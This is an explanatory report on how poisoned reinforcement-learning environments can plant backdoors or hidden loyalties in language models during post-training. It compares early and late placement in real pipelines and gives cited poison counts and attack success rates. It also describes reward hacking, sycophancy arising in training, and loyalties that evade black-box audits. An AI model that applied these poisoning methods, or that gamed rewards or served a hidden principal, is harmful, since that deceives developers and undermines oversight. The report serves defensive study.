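# Poisoned reinforcement-learning environments in post-training: how their position in the pipeline changes the risk

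## What a reinforcement-learning environment is and how one can be poisoned

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is everything after that, usually in several stages, and it turns the text predictor into a product that follows instructions, refuses some requests and carries out long jobs such as repairing software. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a growing part of post-training. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. An RL environment consists of the tasks, the setting in which the model acts on them, and the code or model that computes the score.

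Developers write some environments themselves and buy others. A poisoned environment is one that somebody has altered so that training on it teaches the model a behaviour the developer neither wants nor knows about. The same poisoned environment may do little harm at one point in the pipeline and serious harm at another, because earlier training determines what the model is likely to try inside the environment, and later training can weaken, hide or strengthen what it learned there.

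### One coding task under three training methods

Suppose a function in a code repository misreads dates in leap years, causing one of the repository's tests to fail. A developer who wants a model to get better at fixing such bugs can use this one in at least three ways.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce finished solutions, such as a record of an engineer finding and correcting a faulty line of code. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, averaged over the data, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the supplied response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that response. The formula has no term for whether $y$ is a good repair, so if the record also contains a bad habit, the model learns it along with the fix.

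Preference training uses pairs of candidate repairs, each pair with a label for which repair is better. One method first trains a reward model, a separate network $r$ that scores responses, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred repair, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, so the loss falls as the preferred repair's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm, then trains the language model to earn high scores from $r$, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, raising the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, each measured against its probability under the SFT model. In both methods, the labels are the only source of information about quality,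 so anyone who can swap "preferred" and "rejected" on chosen prompts can train the model to favour the worse repair on those prompts.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no finished solution or label. In a coding environment, for example, the model gets a repository with failing tests, a terminal and an instruction to make the tests pass. It reads files and edits code, and when it stops, the test suite runs on the resulting code. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The test suite is the verifier, the part of the environment that determines the reward. Barber and Denain, who heard from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for an early 2026 article published by the research institute Epoch AI, give a repository with failing tests as their first example of an environment. Other verifiers check a mathematical answer or are language models that grade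 the work against a written rubric.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn these rewards into a weight update. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, used groups of eight attempts. Say two of eight leap-year patches pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing patch gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing patch gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage, so the model becomes more likely to write patches like the two that passed.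 (Working versions of GRPO also cap how far a single update can move the model.)

If all eight attempts get the same score, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain report that buyers therefore want tasks that a model solves sometimes, even if only once in 64 or 128 tries. If exactly one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare behaviour that earns reward, but only when that behaviour turns up in an attempt. In the form of GRPO that Guo and colleagues give, the verifier checks only the final answer, but the update applies to the whole response.

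### Backdoors, broad dispositions and how to measure them

Poisoning may leave a model with a backdoor, an implanted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input pattern, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as one that has learned a conditional instruction and behaves normally under almost all other conditions.

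The planted behaviour may also be broad. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a range from systematic political bias through basic backdoors to "secret loyalties", in which a model works toward an attacker's goals across many situations without needing a trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the behaviour in advance, whereas one who plants a secret loyalty chooses a beneficiary (a hidden principal) and leaves the model to work out what would help. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for the most sophisticated version. Researchers can already build a weaker version. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents what it describes as the first test models with a narrow loyalty to a principal, and according to the title, the loyalty evaded audits that could see only the models' inputs and outputs.

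Nearly all the published numbers concern backdoors, and most are attack success rates (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. Sanderson and colleagues ask the finished model harmful questions containing the trigger and count the harmful answers by hand. They repeat the count without the trigger to get a "clean ASR", which shows whether the backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use.

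ASR is useful but limited. It needs a baseline, because even an unpoisoned model can misbehave on a triggered input. Guo and colleagues measured an ASR between 9% and 25% on their test models before any poisoning. ASR also doesn't measure how harmful each answer is. Sanderson and colleagues found that heavier poisoning at the SFT stage made triggered answers worse even where the ASR was about the same. Only somebody who knows the trigger can compute ASR, so a developer auditing a purchased environment usually can't. ASR is undefined for a loyalty that has no trigger.

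An attack success rate (ASR) near zero does not mean the model is clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the SFT data of two models and measured an ASR of 0 to 0.2% afterwards. After RL on unmodified tasks with an unmodified reward, the ASR was 40 to 98% on inputs like those in training and 13 to 30% on held-out ones, so the measured rate also depends on the choice of test inputs.

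### Four things an attacker might control

An attacker may have altered the starting model's weights before post-training begins. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis of attacks on coding agents, discusses poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and poisoned datasets as ways to make an agent run malicious code. An attacker who controls the starting model can give it almost any behaviour but has no control over the training that follows.

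An attacker who controls the **SFT examples** can write out the desired behaviour word for word, including behaviour the model would never have produced by itself. The examples affect what the model tries in a later stage, though not how that stage scores it. This explains Zhang's result. The poisoned examples taught the models to consult an outside tool that the attacker ran. This habit happened to earn reward, so ordinary RL reinforced it. Zhang also found that the tool's replies during RL could leave biases, such as a preference for a brand, that persisted when the model made no tool calls. An outside service that answers the model during training is arguably a separate access point.

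Whoever writes the tasks for an RL environment chooses the prompts, the files and other material the model sees, and often the reference answers. The model writes its own attempts, so a task author can only encourage behaviour that appears in at least some of them. If the verifier is trusted, the task author also can't change the scoring rule, only what it is applied to.

**The verifier.** An altered verifier can reward the wrong behaviour on tasks that look ordinary. In the earlier example of eight leap-year patches, if the test suite also passes one of the six broken patches, three attempts score 1, the mean becomes 0.375 and the standard deviation becomes about 0.484. The broken patch's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of the two sound patches falls from +1.73 to +1.29, so the update reinforces all three equally. The verifier cannot supply new behaviour, because it scores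 only what the model has already tried.

Sanderson and colleagues found results consistent with this limit using a different kind of scorer, a reward model. When they poisoned only the reward model in a PPO pipeline, flipping up to 5% of its preference pairs, the attack success rate stayed close to zero. When SFT had already planted a backdoor, the same poisoned reward model largely succeeded on all but the smallest model they tested. The comparison with a poisoned verifier is loose because a reward model, unlike a test suite, learns its scores from data.

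In practice these four kinds of access overlap. Barber and Denain define a task as a prompt together with its grader, and vendors often sell the two with the environment as one package. A compromised vendor of coding tasks would then control both the tasks and the verifier. Labs also use successful attempts from an environment as SFT examples, so poison in an environment can enter the pipeline through SFT even if the lab never runs RL on that environment.

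### Why flipped labels have no way into GRPO, and tasks do

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments on preference poisoning and explain why in an appendix. GRPO with a rule-based verifier generates its own attempts, scores them by rule and compares them within the group. It uses no outside preference labels, so there are none for an attacker to flip. They note one exception, a decentralised set-up in which untrusted machines generate the attempts, but exclude it by assuming one trusted operator.

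The argument holds for preference labels but not for the tasks, which an attacker could still supply. Guo and colleagues left the verifier unchanged and added about 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, designed so that the verifier's reward coincided with the unwanted behaviour. On Llama-3-8B trained with mathematics tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 9.0% to 75.7%, while a copy trained only on the clean tasks reached 10.7%. The usual warning signs were missing, since accuracy on general benchmarks was 38.1% for the poisoned model and 37.9% for the clean copy, and their safety scores on inputs without the trigger differed by half a point. Across five models and three subject areas, the ASR after poisoning ranged from about 60% to 76%.

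The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems, and RL was their last training stage before the test. The experiment shows that poisoned tasks can introduce a backdoor, but not how further training would affect it.

The argument about labels also depends on the verifier being trusted. If the verifier is a language model that grades against a rubric, and its developer trained it on preference data, flipped labels in that data can still reach GRPO through the verifier.

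### Sabotage and ordinary mistakes

Most bad environments are probably flawed by accident rather than poisoned. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a mathematical analysis of imperfect verifiers, separates $R(x,y)$, which is 1 if the verifier accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$, from $c(x,y)$, which is 1 if the response is correct. Training maximises the average of $R$. When $R = 1$ and $c = 0$, the model earns reward for a wrong answer, and RL will tend to find such responses. This is usually called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of a good environment.

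A sabotaged verifier has the same mathematical form as a buggy one, but somebody chose where $R$ and $c$ differ, possibly only on triggered inputs, and had a reason to hide that choice. An auditor who finds one wrongly accepted answer may be unable to tell whether it came from a bug or from sabotage. If it was sabotage, repairing the verifier is not enough, because everything else from the same source is also in doubt. Checks against reward hacking can also miss poisoning. They test whether high reward means a solved task, and in the poisoned tasks of Guo and colleagues, the rewarded attempts did solve the task.

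Accidental flaws are common even in well-studied problem sets. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, says that 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI checked had substantial faults.

### Where developers get their environments

The trade in environments has grown quickly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a head of product at Scale AI, a large data supplier, said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Huxiu describes the same shift in China, from labelled data to tasks, environments and verifiers. The sellers include specialised startups and older data-labelling firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. Some have grown by acquisition, as *Mercor buys Deeptune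 to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports. AI labs also build environments in-house, and software companies help to build them around their own products.

In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a typical purchase is a working copy of PowerPoint plus a rubric for grading the slides a model makes in it. Contractors often write the rubrics. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that Mercor works with tens of thousands of experts, including physicians who write rubrics and grade models' answers against them. Many people outside the lab therefore help decide what earns reward. According to Barber and Denain, prices mostly run from $200 to $2,000 per task, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

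An exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as a shared one, so vendors sell many products to several labs. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies supplying Chinese labs, and reports that those labs have bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. One compromised environment could therefore reach several competing models. A 2026 accident showed how this can happen, although it involved environments for testing models rather than training them. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the supplier, Irregular, traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one scenario.

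Huxiu reports that labs run ablations on purchased datasets, training with and without them to see whether they help, and blacklist suppliers whose data are poor. These tests measure usefulness, so they could miss poisoned data such as Guo and colleagues' training sets, which were about as useful as clean ones.

Vendors often do not know at which stage of training customers use their environments. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used environments for RL and how much for producing SFT examples, the founder said the question "would be pretty hard to answer".

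## What "early" and "late" mean in real post-training pipelines

A vendor can't tell whether its environments come early or late if it doesn't know which stage they feed. The developer knows the stage, but "early" is still ambiguous because it can refer to an environment's place in the order of stages, or to the amount or kind of training that follows it. These three usually match in a simple pipeline but often differ in the pipelines that developers published in 2025 and 2026.

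### Three senses of position

The easiest sense of "early" and "late" to state is place in the sequence of stages. If a developer runs SFT, then DPO, then RL, an environment used in RL belongs to the last of three stages. A pipeline diagram shows this order but rarely shows how long each stage runs.

The training that follows an environment runs from the last weight update that used it to the checkpoint the developer releases. Counting starts at the last update because an environment can supply tasks throughout a stage. Suppose a developer uses the leap-year coding environment for the first 100 steps of a final RL stage of 1,000 steps and then drops it. Another 900 steps of training follow the environment, even though it was used in the final stage.

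The kind of training that follows an environment includes both the method (imitating examples, rewarding success, teaching refusals) and the inputs. By this measure, an environment is late if it comes after the last stage that could plausibly correct the behaviour, however much other training remains. If a developer uses an environment after the safety stage but before a long run of mathematics tasks, it is late by this measure but early by the amount of training that follows.

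Some evidence suggests that the kind of training that follows a backdoor matters. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into the starting weights of three coding models. In their main test, clean SFT cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and the clean RL that followed changed it by at most one percentage point. This doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount, because the SFT stage ran for 3,000 updates and the RL stage for only 150 steps.

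An accidental case supports the same conclusion. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a tendency to agree with the user through the training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The rate of agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through the RL stage that followed, presumably because the RL rewards had little to do with agreeing with the user.

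### Composer 2: RL at the very end

Composer 2 is a model that Cursor built for its AI coding tool. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large mix of data, mostly code, then ran a short SFT phase on coding tasks, followed by one large RL stage.

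Cursor introduced the environments at the RL stage. The model made several attempts at each coding task, in settings that imitated real Cursor sessions and used the same tools. No task appeared twice. Later in the run, Cursor raised the share of harder tasks, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns an attempt took. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice, with further rewards and penalties for communication and tool use.

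In its main account, Cursor describes no training after RL and no separate safety stage. An environment in this pipeline is therefore late by sequence and by kind. Whether it is also late by amount depends on when its tasks appear, because the training that follows a task ranges from nearly the whole RL run, if the task appears on the first day, to none, if it appears at the end of the last.

Cursor also changed the training during the stage, watching for unwanted habits and occasionally adding rewards to discourage them. At one point, for example, the model began to write long stretches of reasoning into code comments. If staff can see a habit, they may add a penalty for it later in the same stage, but they probably wouldn't do so for a backdoor that appears only on its trigger.

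### OLMo 3: the same stages, several routes

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 along with the finished models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three post-training stages for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

1. SFT on about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning that two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had generated.
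2. DPO on 200,000 pairs of responses.
3. RL on roughly 100,000 prompts from four domains: mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs check the answers where they can, and a language model judges the rest.

RL improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly, so the stages before RL affect what RL achieves. The standard GRPO formula divides the advantage by $\text{std}(r)$, but the Allen Institute and Cursor both omit this step. Without it, a single passing attempt in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. Rare successes still get a larger advantage than common ones, but the difference is smaller.

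About 90,000 of the SFT examples for the 7B model and about 12,000 of the DPO pairs use prompts from safety datasets. None of the four RL domains is devoted to safety, so a poisoned RL environment would come after nearly all the training aimed at safe behaviour. The 32B model's score on the developers' safety tests still rose during RL, from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after RL, and reached 83.6 with a longer RL run.

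Extending an RL run changes the amount of training without changing the order of the stages. The first release of the 32B Think model had 750 steps of RL. The developers then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1. Had they removed an environment at step 700, 50 steps would have followed it in the first release and 1,600 in the second. But they actually made further passes through the same RL dataset, so the extra steps would have repeated any poisoned environment in it instead of providing clean training.

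It is also unclear how to measure the amount of training in each stage. One SFT run for the 32B model used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, while the RL extension used 224 GPUs for 21 days, about twelve times as much GPU time. But much of the computing in RL goes into generating attempts. Cursor sends the weight changes from every RL step to the servers that generate attempts. For its trillion-parameter model, each compressed change is only a few gigabytes, which Cursor attributes to the small size of RL updates. GPU time could therefore greatly overstate how far a later RL stage moves a model from what it learned earlier. Counting steps is not much better when the stages use different methods.

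The Allen Institute also trained RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the pretrained base model, with no SFT or DPO. An environment in RL-Zero is early by sequence only in the sense that no post-training stage comes before it, and it is late by amount because nothing follows it. Unlike a late environment in the Think pipeline, it has no safety examples from SFT or DPO before it.

Some pipelines have more than one RL stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studies the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through SFT, DPO and then two RL stages. The first RL stage mixes mathematics with instruction following, and the second continues from the resulting model on mathematics alone. If we know only that an environment was used in RL, we can't tell whether another RL stage followed.

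### DeepSeek-V4: specialists, then one model

DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4 models in parallel branches. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, it trained a specialist from the pretrained base model, using SFT and then RL with GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. All the RL environments are in these branches.

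DeepSeek then combined the specialists by on-policy distillation, a method in which one model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of others (the teachers) on text the student writes itself. More than ten specialists served as teachers for a single student. Training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. In practice the student learns mainly from the relevant specialist, for instance from the coding specialist on programming tasks.

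Distillation replaced a stage in the V3.2 pipeline that mixed RL from different domains, and it is the last stage DeepSeek describes. The released model therefore learns from specialist models that were rewarded in their own environments, but receives no reward from those environments itself.

DeepSeek also now has the model under training grade attempts against a rubric when a program can't easily check the task, and trains it with RL to grade better. Poisoned rubric data could then affect the same weights through both the model's answers and its judgements of them.

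### Cases that a stage number does not settle

Because pipelines branch and reuse checkpoints, an environment's position can differ for each released model. To find it for a given model, one can trace the route from the environment to that model and look for the last update whose training signal came from the environment. The signal may be a reward, or an example or target probability from another model that had trained or acted there. All training after that update counts as coming after the environment.

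**All environments in one RL stage.** OLMo 3 Think mixes its four domains, so every RL environment has the same place in the sequence. If the stage is the last, a poisoned environment counts as late, even though many of its tasks come up near the start of the stage. Guo and colleagues used roughly 200 poisoned tasks. If a developer shuffled 200 such tasks through a stage and showed each one once, the last would come up on average 99.5% (200/201) of the way through, and almost no training would follow it. There would still be plenty of clean training alongside the poisoned tasks, because the other tasks update the same weights. If the developer instead confined the environment to the first tenth of the stage, the other nine tenths would follow it. A schedule like Cursor's, with more hard tasks towards the end, would shift a difficult environment later.

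**Specialists that a developer distils or merges.** A poisoned coding environment is late for DeepSeek's coding specialist, because RL is that model's last stage. It is better counted as late for the released model too, even though distillation comes afterwards, because distillation carries the specialist's behaviour into the released weights and no clean stage follows.

This differs from ordinary late placement because the influence is indirect. Distillation compares the student with the specialist only on text that comes up during the process, so the student gets a direct signal about the specialist's response to a trigger only if the trigger appears in that text. Distillation may therefore pass a backdoor on or filter it out. Merging, in which a developer averages the weights of several models, is harder still to classify. If the developer releases the merged model, no training follows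 the environment, but the weights from other branches may dilute the environment's effect.

**Environments that produce SFT examples.** The recorded attempts that labs reuse as SFT examples can come from a different, stronger model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor this way by altering only what the stronger model sees in the environment. The environment's position in the pipeline depends on when the developer trains on the records. In a pipeline of SFT, DPO and RL, an environment whose records are used for the initial SFT is early by sequence and by amount, even if the model that acted in it was already finished. If the developer saves the records for a final round of SFT after RL, the environment is late.

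QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which generated the reasoning for OLMo 3's SFT examples, had already been through RL at other companies. A behaviour learned in an environment late in DeepSeek-R1's training could in principle enter OLMo 3 at its first post-training stage. The Allen Institute would have had no reason to list that environment among its own.

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), OLMo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without writing out its reasoning, starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. It then goes through SFT on about 2.2 million additional examples, followed by DPO and RL. Poison in the Think model's SFT data would be early for both models, but the Instruct model has an extra SFT stage after it. Poison in the Think model's RL stage would reach only the Think model, because the Instruct model branches off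 before that stage.

Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which Cursor built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as a real example of a developer adapting another company's model. If the weights Cursor took had already been through RL at Moonshot, a poisoned environment in that stage would be late in Kimi K2.5's pipeline but early in Composer 2's, because continued pretraining, SFT and a large RL stage would follow it. Cursor could then inspect all of its own environments without finding the poisoned one.

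### The argument for each placement

In the arguments below, a poisoned environment is "early" if several unpoisoned stages follow it, and "late" if it belongs to the last stage before release, after the safety training. People disagree about which placement is more dangerous largely because they disagree about what later training does to an implanted behaviour. Those who worry most about early poisoning expect later stages to build on the behaviour. Others expect later stages to wear it away, so they worry most about late poisoning. Both could be right about different behaviours.

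The case that early poisoning is more dangerous runs as follows:

1. Developers examine a model most closely just before release, and give earlier environments and checkpoints less scrutiny.
2. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a behaviour the model learned early can turn up in its attempts during later RL.
3. RL reinforces whatever turns up in attempts that earn reward, whether or not it helped to earn it.
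4. Clean RL can therefore strengthen an early behaviour that helps with later tasks, or that merely accompanies success.
5. A developer may build several models from one early checkpoint, so the behaviour can reach more than one release.
6. Enough of the behaviour survives the intervening training for this strengthening and spread to matter.
7. A poisoned environment therefore does more harm early than late.

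The case that late poisoning is more dangerous has to overcome two difficulties for the attacker, in premises 4 and 5:

1. Clean training tends to weaken a behaviour that it does not reward.
2. Less clean training follows a late environment, and sometimes none does.
3. A safety stage that is already over cannot correct something the model learns afterwards.
4. Safety training makes the model less likely to attempt harmful actions, and RL can reinforce only what the model attempts, so a late environment may find less to reinforce.
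5. Release tests come soon after the poisoning, while the behaviour is still at full strength, so testers have a better chance of seeing it.
6. The attacker gains more from the lack of later training than it loses through these two difficulties.
7. A poisoned environment therefore does more harm late than early.

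## How much poison is needed: number of items, share of data and share of the reward signal

Both arguments about placement assume that the poisoned environment implants its behaviour. Whether it does depends partly on the amount of poison, which people measure in different ways.

The poison count is the number of poisoned items, and the poison share is that number as a fraction of the training stage's data. For example, 200 poisoned tasks are about 2% of a stage with 10,000 tasks and 0.2% of one with 100,000, which is roughly the size of OLMo 3's RL set. In RL, the share of the reward signal also matters, meaning how much of the total update to the model's weights comes from poisoned tasks. Under GRPO, a task contributes nothing to the update when every attempt at it earns the same reward, so a supplier's share of the signal can be far above or below its share of the tasks.

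One small supplier poses little risk to a developer with a very large training set if the success of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data. But if it depends on the number of poisoned items, a larger training set gives no protection, and it probably brings in more suppliers.

### Near-constant counts in pretraining and fine-tuning

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data mostly assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents were enough to teach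 this behavior at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to post-training. In one, they used SFT on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages on a trigger. At all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests on a trigger. When they fitted equations to the fine-tuning results, the count needed for a given ASR grew roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. If the count were strictly proportional to $\log \log n$, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would raise it by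 only about 26%. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data.

"Near-constant" means constant as the amount of clean data changes, but the number of poisoned examples needed still depends a good deal on other settings. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. In their continued-pretraining experiments, putting more poison in each batch also raised the number. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and denser batches spread the same poison over fewer updates. The order of the data matters too, and these counts are for poison mixed evenly through training.

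The required count also depends on the behaviour and on when it is measured. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks poison in the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model through SFT, DPO and GRPO. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the finished model showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of triggered prompts. At 0.01% and below, the figure was at most 1.4%. The corpus size was fixed, so count and share fell together and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had only one run per rate. But if the rate is a fraction of tokens, 0.01% of this 100-billion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, about 24 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Their figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide for a behaviour that involves taking actions and has to survive post-training.

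### RL can strengthen only what the model already tries

Because a poisoned RL task doesn't supply the unwanted behaviour itself, its effect depends on how often the model's own attempts already show it.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt shows the behaviour. The probability that it appears at least once in a group of $G$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts per task, a behaviour with $p = 5\%$ appears in about 34% of groups, and one with $p = 0.1\%$ appears in about 0.8%.

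Suppose a stage contains 200 poisoned tasks and the model goes through them once. If $p$ is 5%, about 67 of the 200 groups would contain the behaviour. If $p$ is 0.1%, the expected number is 1.6, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that no group contains it. These figures hold $p$ fixed, which is only right at the start, because each time the behaviour earns reward, the update makes it a little more likely. A behaviour that starts at 5% therefore has a good chance of becoming common, while one that starts at 0.1% may never do so, or may need many passes through the data.

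A rare behaviour is more likely to appear when the model makes more attempts per task. If it occurs in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of it appearing at least once rises from 0.8% with 8 attempts to 6.2% with 64. Developers use large groups of attempts so that the model occasionally solves very hard tasks, but this also gives rare unwanted behaviours more chances to appear.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much a safety stage could protect against a poisoned environment that comes after it. If the stage cut $p$ from 5% to 0.1% (numbers chosen for illustration), the behaviour would appear in about one forty-second as many groups. The attacker would need many more tasks for the behaviour to appear in as many groups at the start, or would have to place the environment before the safety stage, while $p$ is still high, and hope that the behaviour survives later training. The protection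 covers only behaviours that safety training targets. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons instructions probably leaves it just as likely to recommend a particular software library. Poison in an earlier stage can also raise $p$ before RL begins, which fits the finding of Sanderson and colleagues that a poisoned reward model did little unless SFT had already planted the backdoor.

Real safety training doesn't bring $p$ to zero. Guo and colleagues observed that safety-trained models rarely give harmful answers, but that the chance of seeing at least one grows with the number of samples. The value of $p$ also depends on the prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, their unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B model gave at least one harmful answer in eight samples for 2% of plain requests and 18% of the same requests with the trigger attached, although no training had yet linked the trigger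 to anything. On another set, HarmBench, the figure rose from 23% to 31%. A developer who measures refusals only on requests without the trigger may therefore underestimate how often a poisoned task would draw out the behaviour.

### Two hundred poisoned tasks among thousands

The most direct evidence on how much poison RL with a trusted verifier needs comes from *Backdoors in RLVR*, for which Guo and colleagues trained five models. Their 200 poisoned tasks made up 2.4% of the total in the runs with 8,000 mathematics tasks, 2.0% with 10,000 coding tasks and 1.5% with 13,000 science tasks. The unwanted behaviour was complying with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

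| Model | ASR before RL | After clean RL (maths) | After poisoned RL (maths) | After poisoned RL (science) | After poisoned RL (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

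The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the ASR rose from 22.5% to 84.2% with mathematics tasks and to 79.6% with coding tasks. Longer reasoning didn't help the model ignore the trigger. The ASR was 83.0% when the reasoning was shorter than 500 tokens and 87.0% when it exceeded 1,500.

Guo and colleagues take eight samples for each harmful request and count a success if any of them is harmful. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, an ASR of 75.7% would correspond to about 16% per sample. Requests differ, so the true average could be higher. The starting figures in the table may be too low for a fair comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives 13.9%, which is almost exactly the average over three benchmarks for plain requests without the trigger. With the trigger, the unpoisoned model averaged 23.5%. The rise after poisoning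 is large either way, but part of it may be due to the trigger alone.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share comes from models that Guo and colleagues trained on the 200 poisoned tasks alone. Adding thousands of clean tasks cut the poisoned share from 100% to about 2% but barely changed the ASR. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the ASR was 74.0% with the poisoned tasks alone and 75.7% with the mixture. The mixture gave the higher figure in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, by at most 3.8 points. Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data and report that results stayed largely similar when the number of poisoned tasks was fixed.

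However, the models were exposed to more poison than a count of 200 tasks suggests. Each model went through the data five times and attempted each task eight times per pass, so it made about 8,000 attempts at poisoned tasks. The mathematics run used batches of 256 tasks and had about 160 updates, each using an average of six poisoned tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2 on each task only once, and in a run like that, 200 poisoned tasks would supply a fifth as many groups of attempts.

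Guo and colleagues compared their RL backdoor with backdoors they planted through SFT and through RL from human feedback (RLHF), which takes its rewards from a reward model. About 50 SFT examples had as much effect as 200 RL tasks. RLHF was the least effective, even though it required poisoning both the reward model and the training prompts. This ordering fits the limit on what RL can reinforce, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The SFT runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a learning rate 200 times that of the RL runs. Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. Guo and colleagues also trained each model in this comparison on poison alone, so the result doesn't show how many poisoned examples a large, mostly clean SFT dataset would need.

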